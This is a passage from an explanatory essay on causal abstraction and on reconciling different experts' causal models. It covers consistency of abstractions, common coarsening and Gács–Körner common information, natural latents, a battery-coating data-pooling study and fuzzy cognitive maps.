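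The last definition in the sequence, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each coarse variable to be a function of its own cluster of fine variables. The clusters don't overlap, and one further cluster holds the variables that we ignore. Ben's model qualifies for D, since G comes from L and H, and D comes from itself. A model with both T and G doesn't qualify, because T and G would both have to be functions of the same cluster. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. They also conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some technical exceptions.

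Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, consider the ban on overlapping clusters a shortcoming. They avoid it by first redescribing the fine model in new variables without losing any information, which they call a *bijective translation*. Such a translation relates the two economists' descriptions of a couple, one by the two incomes and the other by their total and gap. Setting the total while leaving the gap alone corresponds to changing both incomes to values that depend on the gap the couple would have had anyway. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that modify a variable's equation as well as those that replace it with a constant. They prove that every bijective translation then passes the consistency test. This method doesn't help with T and G, because five of their nine combinations correspond to no state.

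Other authors start from the causal graph and cluster its nodes. In *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2025), Schooltink and Zennaro show that, under certain consistency conditions, this approach is equivalent to constructive abstraction and to a related definition by Rischel, so results proved for one can carry over to the others. The conditions matter because Ana's and Ben's models have the same graph, with one arrow from the cause to D, but only Ben's passes the test.

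### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues show that we can break any map based on clusters into three steps:

1. *Marginalisation* drops some variables and links their causes directly to their effects.
2. *Variable merge* replaces each cluster of variables with one variable that records all their values.
3. *Value merge* stops distinguishing some of a variable's values.

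Suppose the fine model also includes a drug that lowers L. To get Ben's model, we drop the drug, merge L and H into one variable with four values, and then merge the values 00 and 11. To get Ana's, we take the same first two steps and then merge 01 and 10. So Ana and Ben disagree only about the third step, which is also where Ana's model fails for D.

Each step can fail differently. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can safely drop a variable from an acyclic model if no allowed intervention sets it. In the prison example, dropping tension is therefore safe until the governor considers his programme to keep tension low. That intervention, do(B = 0), has no counterpart in the smaller model.

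Merging variables preserves the distinctions between their values, but it can remove interventions. Once L and H are a single variable, the model no longer has an intervention that sets L and leaves H to its usual causes. Merging values is safe if they have the same effects on everything else in the model. Geiger and colleagues mention the philosopher Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" is safe when modeling that bird's pecking, but it would not be safe for a second bird trained to peck only at crimson.

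### Aligning people through a finer or a coarser model

A policymaker can use these maps to relate several people's models by looking for either one fine-grained model that abstracts to all of them or one coarse model to which they all abstract.

With a fine model, people can keep their own variables, and even a person whose own model fails the test can get help. If Ana asks about the effect of do(T = 1) on E, the policymaker can look up states 01 and 10, see that both have a risk of 0.3, and give her that answer. If Ana asks about D, the policymaker has to ask whether she means to raise L or H. However, somebody has to know the fine risks, and many different fine models fit Lena and Hugo's averages, for example.

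People who adopt a shared coarse model give up some distinctions but don't have to learn anyone else's. For example, if the prison expert drops tension from their model and a colleague drops guards' resignations, both are left with the equation C = A. Schooltink and Zennaro used the same approach for the two groups of ecologists. However, some sets of variables have no useful coarse model in common.

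Agreement in the coarse model can hide disagreement about the details. Suppose a third expert thinks that crowding leads to violence because guards can't watch everyone. Her model also reduces to C = A, but she would expect the governor's programme to fail. The governor can use the shared model to decide how crowded the prison should be, but not whether to reduce tension or hire more guards.

The two approaches also work together. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations *compose*, meaning that if one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third. If Ben's model is correct and he has a correct map from it to a shared coarse model, nobody needs to compare the shared model with the four-state model separately.

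### When several maps pass

A map can pass every test and still match the wrong variables. Suppose a second hospital measures the same two blood factors but calls them X and Y, and nobody knows which is which. Both hospitals record E in the same way, so they look for a map under which their models of E agree. Because the risk of E depends only on how many of the factors equal 1, a map passes whether it matches X with L and Y with H, or X with H and Y with L.

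Suppose X is really L, but the hospitals choose the second map and use the first hospital's model to estimate the risk of D. A patient with X = 1 and Y = 0 is in state 10, where the risk is 0.4. But the map places her in state 01, so her doctor estimates her risk as 0.1.

Comparing the models of D would have exposed this mistake, but using D alone allows a different one. States 00 and 11 have the same risk of D, so a map that exchanges them also passes. This map takes X = 1 to mean H = 0 and Y = 1 to mean L = 0. A patient with a 0.1 risk of E would then appear to have a risk of 0.5. Only the correct map passes for both outcomes, because no two states have the same pair of risks.

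Adding outcomes often narrows the choice of map, but it can't guarantee that the remaining map is right, because two models of different blood factors could happen to contain the same numbers. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exchanging variables' labels always produces an exact transformation. A theory of causal models should have this property, since labels have no effects, but it also means that we can't use the theory to determine what a label refers to. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations.

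People therefore have to anchor some variables by shared reference, by establishing that a variable in one model and a variable in the other refer to the same thing in the world. The hospitals had already done this for E when they agreed on how to record it. For the blood factors, both laboratories could test the same samples. A sample with L = 1 and H = 0 would rule out the first mistake, and one with L = 0 and H = 0 would rule out the second. The hospitals could also give patients a drug known to lower L and see whether X or Y changes. This second method suits causal models because it ties an intervention in each model to the same physical action.

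### Approximate abstraction and how errors add up

Few coarse models in science are exactly right. Beckers and colleagues discuss a model of El Niño by Chalupka and others, in which wind speeds over the Pacific affect sea temperatures. The fine model has a wind speed and a temperature for each point on a grid. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The coarse model's predictions are only approximately correct.

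Beckers and colleagues measure how wrong a coarse model is by the distance between the results of the two routes around the square. In a model without probabilities, the error is the largest distance for any allowed intervention in any context. In a probabilistic model, they average the distance over contexts for each allowed intervention and take the largest average. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. They let the user choose the distance, so that a researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it no weight.

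In the running example, we can use the difference between the fine risk and the coarse risk as the distance. If each person uses the average risk in each cell, the largest errors are:

| Variable | Largest error for D | Largest error for E |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's difference, G | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ana's total, T | 0.15 | 0 |
| Carla's "does L exceed H?" | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Carla's variable is a better approximation for D than Ana's, even though it has only two values and Ana's has three. Her "no" cell contains risks of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so her average of 0.167 is within 0.07 of each. A coarser variable can be more accurate than a finer one if it merges states with similar effects.

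The largest error may exaggerate the problem if the worst intervention is rare, so Beckers and colleagues also give a version that weights the error from each fine intervention by its probability under the intervention distribution. If Ana's clinic raises L half the time and H half the time, her figure of 0.25 is exactly right on average, but her error by this measure is still 0.15 because overestimates don't cancel underestimates. The better measure depends on the decision. A health service estimating the number of cases may need only the average, but a patient needs to know her own risk.

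We can also think of an approximate model as an exact abstraction of a slightly different world. Ana's model would be exactly right if states 01 and 10 both had a risk of 0.25. Beckers and colleagues prove that when each coarse variable comes from its own cluster, we can always make the abstraction exact by changing the fine model's equations. Ana's case shows that changing only the coarse model's equations may not be enough.

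Errors can accumulate when people use several maps in a row. Suppose Ben estimates the risk for G = 0 from a small sample and gets 0.22 instead of 0.2. His largest error compared with the four-state model is 0.02. Carla's largest error compared with Ben's model is 0.067, at G = −1. Her largest error compared with the four-state model can't exceed the sum, 0.087, because the distance between two numbers is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Here it is 0.067, because the two errors affect different states.

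Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that a measure of abstraction error should always ensure that the errors of the individual steps limit the error of the whole chain. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses a measure from Rischel's earlier work, the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over all the interventions. This distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Merging states can never increase it, so an error at one step doesn't grow at the next.

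Other distances don't have this advantage. Suppose a fine model predicts the spending of each of 50 households to within £10, and a coarse model contains only their total spending. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total could be wrong by £500. Beckers and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the fine model's error by the largest factor by which coarsening can stretch a distance, which is 50 here. An error that arises only after coarsening doesn't need this factor.

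Even without stretching, errors can add up over a long chain of maps. Ten maps with an error of 0.02 each could together be wrong by 0.2, which is the difference between the risks of D in states 00 and 10. This sum is only an upper limit on the total error, so it is better to compare the first and last models directly if both are available.

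## Common coarsening, and what is lost without a useful one

People who want to share a coarse model need variables that each of them can compute from their own records. Such a variable can only make distinctions that everyone's records make, so the most detailed one is the finest common coarsening of their partitions. It is easy to find, but it may be useless for predicting or changing the outcomes they care about.

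### Finding the common coarsening

We can find the common coarsening of two partitions by joining every two states that share a cell in either partition. Two states are in the same cell of the common coarsening if a series of joins leads from one to the other. We can't separate two joined states, because at least one of the two people can't tell them apart. We also don't have to merge any cells of the common coarsening, because every cell of the original partitions lies inside a single one of them.

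For Ana and Ben, we can arrange the states in a grid, with Ana's total T in the rows and Ben's difference G in the columns. Two states share a cell if they are in the same row or the same column:

| | G = −1 | G = 0 | G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | | 00 | |
| T = 1 | 01 | | 10 |
| T = 2 | | 11 | |

States 01 and 10 share a row, states 00 and 11 share a column, and nothing connects the two pairs. The common coarsening is therefore {00, 11}, {01, 10}, so it distinguishes only whether L equals H. Ana knows they are equal if her total is 0 or 2, and Ben knows it if his difference is 0.

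Here is the grid for Ana and Carla:

| | L does not exceed H | L exceeds H |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 00 | |
| T = 1 | 01 | 10 |
| T = 2 | 11 | |

State 10 shares a row with 01, and 01 shares a column with 00 and 11. This links all four states, so the only common coarsening of Ana's and Carla's variables is the variable with one value.

*Maximum Entropy Functions* (Salamatian, Cohen and Médard, 2016) finds the groups from the same graph of overlapping cells that we used earlier to decide whether Ana's and Ben's averages determine the fine risks. The graph's two separate chains are the two cells of Ana's and Ben's common coarsening.

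With three or more people, we can find the common coarsening of two partitions, then combine the result with the third, and so on. Each new person may merge cells but never splits them. Adding Carla to Ana and Ben adds no cells to their common refinement, but it removes the only distinction in their common coarsening.

The result also depends on whether people combine their records before they look for a common coarsening. Suppose Iris records only whether L equals H. She has no useful variable in common with Lena, who records L, or with Hugo, who records H. But if Lena and Hugo first combine their records, they can work out everything Iris knows. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2015) uses a case of this form to illustrate Claude Shannon's point that refining and coarsening do not obey the distributive law that holds for multiplication and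 addition. A policymaker should therefore let people combine their records where they can, and coarsen only afterwards.

A common coarsening with more than one cell can still be worthless. Of the two economists, one records only a couple's total income and the other only the gap between the partners' incomes. Suppose both use whole pounds. The total and the gap differ by twice the second partner's income, so they are either both odd or both even. If every combination of incomes is possible, all the couples with an even total form one cell and all those with an odd total form another. The economists' finest common variable is therefore whether the total is odd or even, which doesn't help either of them.

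### When two people study the same outcome

A variable is *exact* for an outcome if all the states within each of its cells have the same effect on that outcome, and so it passes the test of interventional consistency. If two people's variables are both exact for an outcome, their common coarsening must be too.

To prove this, take any two states in the same cell of the common coarsening. A series of joins connects them. Each join links two states that share a cell of one person's partition, and because that person's variable is exact, those two states have the same effect. The effect therefore stays the same from the first state in the series to the last.

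So if the effect varies at all, the common coarsening has at least two cells. For example, suppose the risk of some third outcome is 0.1 when L equals H and 0.3 when it doesn't. Ana's and Ben's variables are both exact for this outcome, although they cross-cut. Both could record whether L equals H instead and predict the outcome as well as before.

We can also see the result from the *causal partition*, which *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines as grouping states together exactly when they have the same effect on the outcome under manipulation. A variable is exact if its partition refines the causal partition. If two people's partitions both refine the causal partition, it is one of their common coarsenings, so their finest common coarsening also refines it.

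The causal partition can differ from the observational partition, which groups states with the same observed risk. In Chalupka and colleagues' main example, people see pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar or both. The horizontal bar makes some behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely, and puts a vertical bar in the picture. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar by hand has no effect on it. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in rare coincidences, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. A researcher can therefore group states by observed risk and test one state from each group instead of every state.

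A similar result holds for prediction without intervention. Suppose Ben's variable adds nothing to our knowledge of an outcome once we know Ana's, and hers adds nothing once we know his. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* uses the same step-by-step argument to show that the probability of the outcome is then constant on each connected group. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) treats the case where everything is in one connected group, so neither variable gives any information about the outcome.

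### How the result can fail to apply

If the effect on an outcome varies but two people's common coarsening has only one cell, at least one of their variables isn't exact for that outcome. The two people may be interested in different outcomes. For example, Ana's total is exact for E and Ben's difference is exact for D, but neither variable is exact for both. Their common coarsening is exact for neither outcome, because the risk of D may be 0.1 or 0.4 when L and H differ, and the risk of E may be 0.1 or 0.5 when they are equal.

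People can also study different outcomes without noticing, because they divide the same outcome differently. Suppose an illness can be absent, mild or severe. One doctor records whether it is severe, and another records whether the patient has it at all. Both might say their variable determines the risk of "the illness", but a variable can be exact for severe illness and not for illness of any kind. If each doctor's variable fixed the probabilities of all three possibilities, the result would apply again. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the work of Chalupka and colleagues by constructing a causal partition of the outcomes as well as the causes.

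Often, though, the variables aren't exact for anything. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that the effects of everyday coarse variables usually depend heavily on how somebody intervenes. In its example, X₁ influences Y₁, Y₂ influences X₂, and a researcher studies only the average X and the average Y. X could be advertising and Y sales, measured in two towns. Raising average advertising by spending more in the first town changes average sales, but spending more in the second town doesn't. Raising sales in the second town changes average advertising, so even the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available.

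Variables that are nearly exact may have no useful common coarsening either. Suppose the risk of an illness rises by half a percentage point with each year of age. One clinic groups patients by age into 0–9, 10–19, 20–29 and so on, and another uses 0–4, 5–14, 15–24 and so on. Risk varies by at most 4.5 percentage points within any group, so both clinics' models are fairly accurate. But each group overlaps the next one in the other clinic's scheme, so any common coarsening must put all ages in one cell. That cell includes newborns and 90-year-olds, whose risks differ by 45 percentage points.

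### Measuring the loss

One measure of the loss is *entropy*, which is the average amount of information we get by learning a variable's value. If the values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The fine state in the running example has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Ana's total and Ben's difference each have 1.5 bits, and the common coarsening, which is whether L equals H, has 1 bit. Ana and Ben each lose half a bit by switching to it. Ana can no longer tell a total of 0 from 2, and Ben can no longer tell a difference of −1 from 1.

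Entropy counts every distinction, whether or not it matters to anyone. To measure the cost to patients, suppose that a doctor can set the variable she uses to any value, and wants the lowest possible risk. If the chosen cell contains several states, we can assume an even mix of them, as *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) does when it carries out coarse interventions in a fine model. The lowest risks the doctor can achieve are then:

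| Variable | Entropy in bits | Lowest risk of D | Lowest risk of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine state | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ana's total | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ben's difference | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Whether L equals H | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Carla's "does L exceed H?" | 0.811 | 0.167 | 0.3 |
| One-value variable | 0 | 0.225 | 0.3 |

If Ana and Ben use only their common coarsening, the lowest achievable risk of D rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and that of E rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The last row gives the same risks as leaving patients alone. Relative to those risks, a doctor can reduce the risk of D by 0.125 using Ben's variable, but by only 0.025 using the shared variable. She can reduce the risk of E by 0.2 using Ana's variable, but not at all using the shared one. Ana and Ben each lose a third of their information by switching to the shared variable, and patients lose 80% of the possible reduction in the risk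 of D and all of the reduction in the risk of E.

The table also shows that a variable with less entropy can be more useful. Carla's variable has less entropy than the shared one, but a doctor can use it to reach a lower risk of D because it separates the state with a risk of 0.4 from the others.

These figures depend on the even mix, but a doctor could choose a better one only by using a distinction that the shared variable leaves out.

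### Gács–Körner common information

In 1973 the information theorists Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people have in common if each must calculate the shared variable from their own data. For two variables X and Y, the *Gács–Körner common information* is the largest entropy of any variable W that is a function of X and also a function of Y:

K(X; Y) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(Y)

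The best W is the finest common coarsening, so the common information is its entropy. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, imagine two camera systems at a road junction, one of which labels a vehicle "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". A third system has only the labels, and it can translate both sets into "light vehicle". It looks for the most detailed set of labels on which the two systems always agree.

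Common information is never greater than *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another on average. Mutual information is the sum of the two variables' entropies minus the entropy of the pair. For Ana and Ben it is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, the same as their common information. Karakasis and Saad note that the two measures are equal exactly when the variables are independent once we know the common part. This holds for Ana and Ben because Ben's difference is always 0 if L equals H, and Ana's total is always 1 if it doesn't. Either way, one of the two figures is fixed, so neither gives any more information about the other.

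For Ana and Carla, the mutual information is 1.5 + 0.811 − 2 = 0.311 bits, but the common information is zero. Carla's answer is evidence about Ana's total. If L exceeds H, the total must be 1, and otherwise the three totals are equally likely. But the only variables that both Ana and Carla can calculate are constants.

Examining more patients wouldn't help Ana and Carla agree. Suppose they examine the same long series of patients, and each calculates a string of digits from her own records without talking to the other, aiming for the two strings to match almost every time. Gács and Körner proved that such strings can contain no more information per patient than the common information for a single patient. Ana and Ben can agree on one bit per patient, but Ana and Carla can agree on practically nothing, however long the series is. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) bases its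 argument on a grid like the ones above, in which possible states connect if they share a row or a column.

### Why common information is fragile

A common coarsening groups states according to which combinations of values are possible, regardless of how likely they are. The probabilities of the groups affect the amount of common information, but if there is only one group, the amount is zero. Suppose that once in a thousand patients, a laboratory error makes Ben record a difference of 0 for somebody in state 01. The combination of T = 1 and G = 0 is now possible, which connects the two groups in Ana and Ben's grid and reduces their common information from 1 bit to zero. In an example from Banerjee, any change in the probabilities that makes the missing combinations possible, however small, causes the same fall.

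The measure is therefore zero for most realistic data. Karakasis and Saad point out that it is zero for any two jointly normal variables unless they are perfectly correlated. Two instruments whose readings had a correlation of 0.999 would have about 4.5 bits of mutual information but no common information.

In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure, the least information a third variable must contain to make the first two independent. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that this measure changes only gradually when the probabilities change. But people generally can't work out the third variable's value from their own records, so they can't use it as a shared variable.

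### Allowing some disagreement

Salamatian and colleagues still require each person to calculate a variable from their own data, but let the two results differ occasionally. They look for functions f and g that maximize the entropy of f(X) while keeping the uncertainty about f(X), given g(Y), below a chosen limit. In their application, two computers send related files to a third, and a helper sends corrections whenever the two results differ. In Ben's case, for 999 patients in 1,000, he and Ana would still agree about whether L equals H, and a helper could correct the remaining cases with about 0.011 bits per patient.

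The clinics with different age groups could agree on a variable such as "under 40". The second clinic could count its group for ages 35 to 44 as under 40. If patients are spread evenly over ages 0 to 89, the clinics would then disagree only about those aged 40 to 44, who make up 5.6 per cent of patients. The variable has an entropy of 0.99 bits, although the clinics' exact common information is zero.

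Finding the best pair of functions is hard in general. Salamatian and colleagues suggest a faster approximate method. It scores each value of X and Y so that the two people's scores are as strongly correlated as possible, then splits the values at a threshold. For variables with finitely many values, like these, the highest possible correlation, called the *maximal correlation*, is 1 exactly when the variables have some common information.

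For Ana and Carla, the maximal correlation is only 0.58. The method would match Ana's question "is the total 1?" with Carla's "does L exceed H?", and their answers would differ for every patient in state 01, a quarter of all patients. They would differ no more often if Ana always answered "no". Allowing some disagreement therefore solves the problem of rare errors, but it helps little when people's variables really divide the patients differently.

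*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the definition in another way, by letting each person's function involve chance. Two observations that can occur together must give the shared variable the same probabilities. This change alone gains nothing when there are finitely many values, because if we treat the shared variable as an outcome, the earlier step-by-step argument shows that its probabilities must be constant on each connected group. The gain comes from the training method, which penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities instead of forbidding them.

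Kleinman and colleagues trained neural networks on pairs of pictures that had some features in common. In one dataset, the pictures in a pair could differ only in the colours of the floor, wall and object. In another, they could differ only in the object's horizontal and vertical position. In both cases, the method correctly separated the common features from the rest without labels. This is good evidence that it can find a common part in complex data. But the researchers had built an exact common part into each pair, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people's variables only nearly match.

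Rare disagreements can also become common after an intervention. Suppose that state 01 occurred naturally in only one patient in a thousand. Ana's "is the total 1?" and Carla's "does L exceed H?" would then almost always have the same answer, and they might treat the two questions as one variable. But a drug that raises H in patients with neither factor would put every treated patient in state 01, where Ana would answer "yes" and Carla "no". If they predicted the risk of D from past patients with a total of 1, they would expect about 0.4, but the treated patients' risk is 0.1. For causal purposes, people therefore have to look for a common coarsening of all the states that interventions could produce, including those that hardly ever occur naturally.

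### Natural latents

So far, we have looked for a shared variable after seeing both people's partitions. *Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, asks when one person can be sure in advance that her variable will translate. As mentioned earlier, Alice and Bob each explain some observations with a hidden, or *latent*, variable. The paper makes these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂.
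- They assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- In each person's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers also meets a condition called *redundancy*, which requires that it can be calculated from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

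The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose that Alice's variable is a natural latent and we know the value of Bob's. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent. If we calculate Alice's variable once from X₁ and once from X₂, the two results must also be independent, but they always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose that Bob's variable determines Alice's whichever mediating variable he uses. He could use X₁, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well.

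An exact natural latent is therefore a common coarsening of X₁ and X₂ that explains all the dependence between them. It exists exactly when common information equals mutual information. If we treat Ana's total and Ben's difference as the two observations, the variable that records whether L equals H is a natural latent. Anyone who assigns the same probabilities to these observations, and has a latent variable that explains the dependence between them, can work out from that variable whether L equals H. Ana's total and Carla's answer have no natural latent, because the only variable we can calculate from either one alone is a constant, which doesn't explain their dependence.

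Natural latents are less fragile than common information, because the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. If Bob's variable fails mediation by at most *a* bits, and the uncertainty about Alice's variable given either observation is at most *b* bits, then the uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is at most *a* + 2*b* bits. In one of their examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The latent variable is whether most tosses in the first batch are heads. The uncertainty about this given the second batch is only 0.058 bits, so the uncertainty given the coin's bias is at most about 0.12 bits. With Ben's one error in a thousand patients, the uncertainty about whether L equals H, given his record, is about 0.01 bits. Given a variable that fully explains the dependence between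 his records and Ana's, the uncertainty would be at most about 0.02 bits.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions leaves less room for approximation. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, the online post that accompanies the paper, Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorems don't always hold approximately when the predictions agree only approximately. They mention a different version of the theory that avoids this problem. The limitation is serious for pooling, because experts whose models need pooling usually disagree about some predictions. In the post, Wentworth and Lorell also withdraw a proof that whenever there is a looser kind of natural latent, which involves chance, there is also one of the kind described here. The proof would have extended the results, but they found a fatal flaw in it, and the question is still open.

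The theorem is about predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that two people agree about interventions. Wentworth and Lorell draw graphs with arrows, but only to describe how a probability distribution factors. Suppose two rooms are always at the same temperature. Alice thinks a boiler in the cellar heats both. Bob thinks a stove heats the first room, which heats a pipe that warms the second. They make the same predictions about the two rooms, and both use the temperature to explain why the rooms match, so their variables translate perfectly. But if somebody opens a window in the first room, Alice expects the second room to stay warm and Bob expects it to cool.

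The open window could also break the redundancy condition. If Alice is right, the two rooms are now at different temperatures, and nobody can work out one from the other. The guarantee would extend to interventions only if Alice and Bob agreed on the result of each one and the same calculation still gave the same answer from either room's temperature. This might be true of interventions that heat or cool both rooms together, but not of those that affect only one.

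## Attempts to align real models

Ana and Ben could compare their variables because both accepted the same four states. People who build models independently have no such shared list, so somebody has to decide which variables correspond. In the prison and domestic-violence mergers described earlier, variables with the same name were treated as the same variable. Other researchers have had to work harder to match variables. The best evidence of a correct match would be that interventions on the matched variables have matching effects. Better predictions from the combined data would be weaker evidence, and similar wording would be weaker still.

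### Two laboratories that coat battery electrodes

To make a battery electrode, a machine spreads a wet slurry in a thin layer and dries it. A technician sets the *comma gap*, which controls how much slurry the machine spreads. The *mass loading* is the resulting weight of dry coating per square centimetre, and it determines how much energy the battery can store. Measurements are expensive, so laboratories would benefit from pooling them.

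*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, by Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, relates the models of two research groups, one in France and one at the University of Warwick. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first real-world use of a method that learns an abstraction between causal models. The two groups had recorded different things:

| | French group | Warwick group |
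|---|---|---|
| Data | 656 results from 82 combinations of settings | Recordings from one machine over about three hours |
| Gap | Six settings, from 50 to 400 micrometres | A bar position, and a percentage that multiplies it |
| Mass loading | One figure per result | Figures from 800 locations, every eight seconds |
| Share of active material in the slurry | Four values | Always 96 per cent |
| Other variables | Solid-to-liquid ratio, viscosity, porosity | None used |

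The researchers did much of the matching by hand. They multiplied Warwick's bar position by the percentage to get a gap, and averaged the 100 most central locations into two figures for mass loading. They dropped the French group's other variables, all its results with a different share of active material, and those with gap settings of 50, 300 and 400, which were far outside Warwick's range. This left 64 of the 656 French results, along with 239 from Warwick. They then sorted mass loading into five bins.

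They treated Warwick's model as the more detailed one and matched its gap to the French gap and its two mass loadings to the single French mass loading. An algorithm then had to match only the values, assigning Warwick's six gap settings to the three French ones and the 25 possible pairs of mass-loading bins to the five French bins. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁰ ways to do this.

The algorithm searches for the assignment that comes closest to interventional consistency. For each gap setting, it translates Warwick's results into French bins and tries to minimise the Jensen–Shannon distance between them and the French results for the corresponding setting. It can't try every assignment, so it starts with Warwick values that map partly to one French value and partly to another, then adjusts the proportions step by step until they are close to 0 or 1.

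The algorithm could also reduce the distance by leaving some French values unused, so the researchers added a penalty for this. A map can score well on consistency and still be a poor match. In one invented test case, removing the penalty left the distance about the same (0.68 instead of 0.72), but the learned map was significantly further from the best one, which the researchers had found by checking every possible map.

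With the battery data, the algorithm matched 75 with 75 and 200 with 200, and kept the settings in between roughly in order. The researchers had expected this, but they point out that a map that scrambled the gap settings and the mass loadings together could also have had a very low error. The two hospitals had the same difficulty with their unlabelled blood factors. The agreement at 75 and 200 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Warwick took no measurements at those settings, and the researchers extrapolated the data for them from Warwick's other measurements using a linear model.

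To find out whether pooling helped, they held out the French results for one gap setting at a time and predicted them from other data:

| Training data | Test data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| French results at the other settings | French results at the held-out setting | 1.86 |
| The same, plus all translated Warwick data | French results at the held-out setting | 0.22 |
| The same, plus translated Warwick data at the other settings | French and translated Warwick results at the held-out setting | 1.22 |

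When Warwick's data covered the missing setting, the typical error fell from about 1.4 bins to about half a bin. The third error isn't directly comparable with the other two because its test data include Warwick's results. The errors also varied widely; the first was 1.86 ± 1.75.

The figure of 0.22 probably makes the method look better than it is. As the paper describes the procedure, the algorithm learned its map from models based on all 64 French results, including those that the researchers later held out. It had therefore already adjusted Warwick's data to resemble the results that those data were used to predict. The comparison also leaves out the simpler option of joining the datasets without learning a map, which was possible because the researchers had already converted both groups' figures to the same units.

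Two later papers use the same data. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) reports a lower prediction error with a different learning method, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) fits linear equations to the two groups' data. Both keep the handmade pairing of gap with gap and mass loading with mass loading, so neither tests it.

### Adding up causal maps

A *fuzzy cognitive map* is a causal graph in which each arrow has a weight from −1 (a strong decrease) to 1 (a strong increase). People can draw one without writing equations. To simulate it, a researcher gives every concept a value between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates these values using the weights, usually until they settle. Holding a concept's value fixed during the simulation works much like an intervention.

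These maps can contain loops, so the average of several maps is always another map. The impossibility theorem of Bradley and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires acyclic graphs. But anyone who adds or averages maps still has to decide which concepts in different maps are the same.

Özesmi's *Ecosystems in the Mind* describes a study of the Kızılırmak Delta in Turkey, where villagers, officials and conservation groups disagreed about how to protect the wetlands. In 1997 and 1998 he asked people to name the most important variables in the delta and draw arrows between them. He obtained 31 maps: 15 from villagers, two from owners of holiday homes, seven from conservation groups and seven from government officials. The villagers named more variables than the officials and conservation groups did, mostly to do with farming and livestock.

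Özesmi combined the maps by adding the weights on each arrow, counting every map equally. Arrows that people agreed on became stronger, and arrows with opposite signs cancelled out. Cancelling can hide evidence that variables were wrongly matched. Suppose one villager says that a higher water level helps farming and another says that it harms farming, because the first is thinking of summer and the second of spring floods. Their opposite signs suggest that they mean different variables, but adding the arrows makes it look as if neither villager had drawn one. Özesmi mentions a proposal by Zhang and Chen for a calculus that distinguishes negative, neutral and positive effects when combining such maps.

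Addition can also count the same effect twice. Adding the prison experts' graphs, for example, would give crowding both a direct route to violence and a route through tension. Özesmi quotes Eden's warning that a combined map no longer represents anybody's thinking.

Maps that people draw freely are also large. *Ecological Models Based on People's Knowledge* (Özesmi and Özesmi, 2004) reports an average of 23 variables and 37 arrows per map across its six studies. Researchers often *condense* such maps by replacing several similar variables with one category. According to *A new quantitative method for simplifying complex fuzzy cognitive maps* (Obiedat, Al-yousef and colleagues, 2020), earlier studies did this subjectively. Someone who grouped variables by name would combine LDL and HDL as "cholesterol". The arrows from LDL and HDL to heart disease have opposite signs, so adding them could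 make cholesterol appear to have little or no effect.

### The pike fishery and its list of concepts

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, asked whether many people's combined maps could match those of scientists. They combined maps of the factors that affect pike, drawn by 218 anglers, angling club managers and fisheries managers in north-western Germany, and compared the result with the combined maps of 17 fishery scientists.

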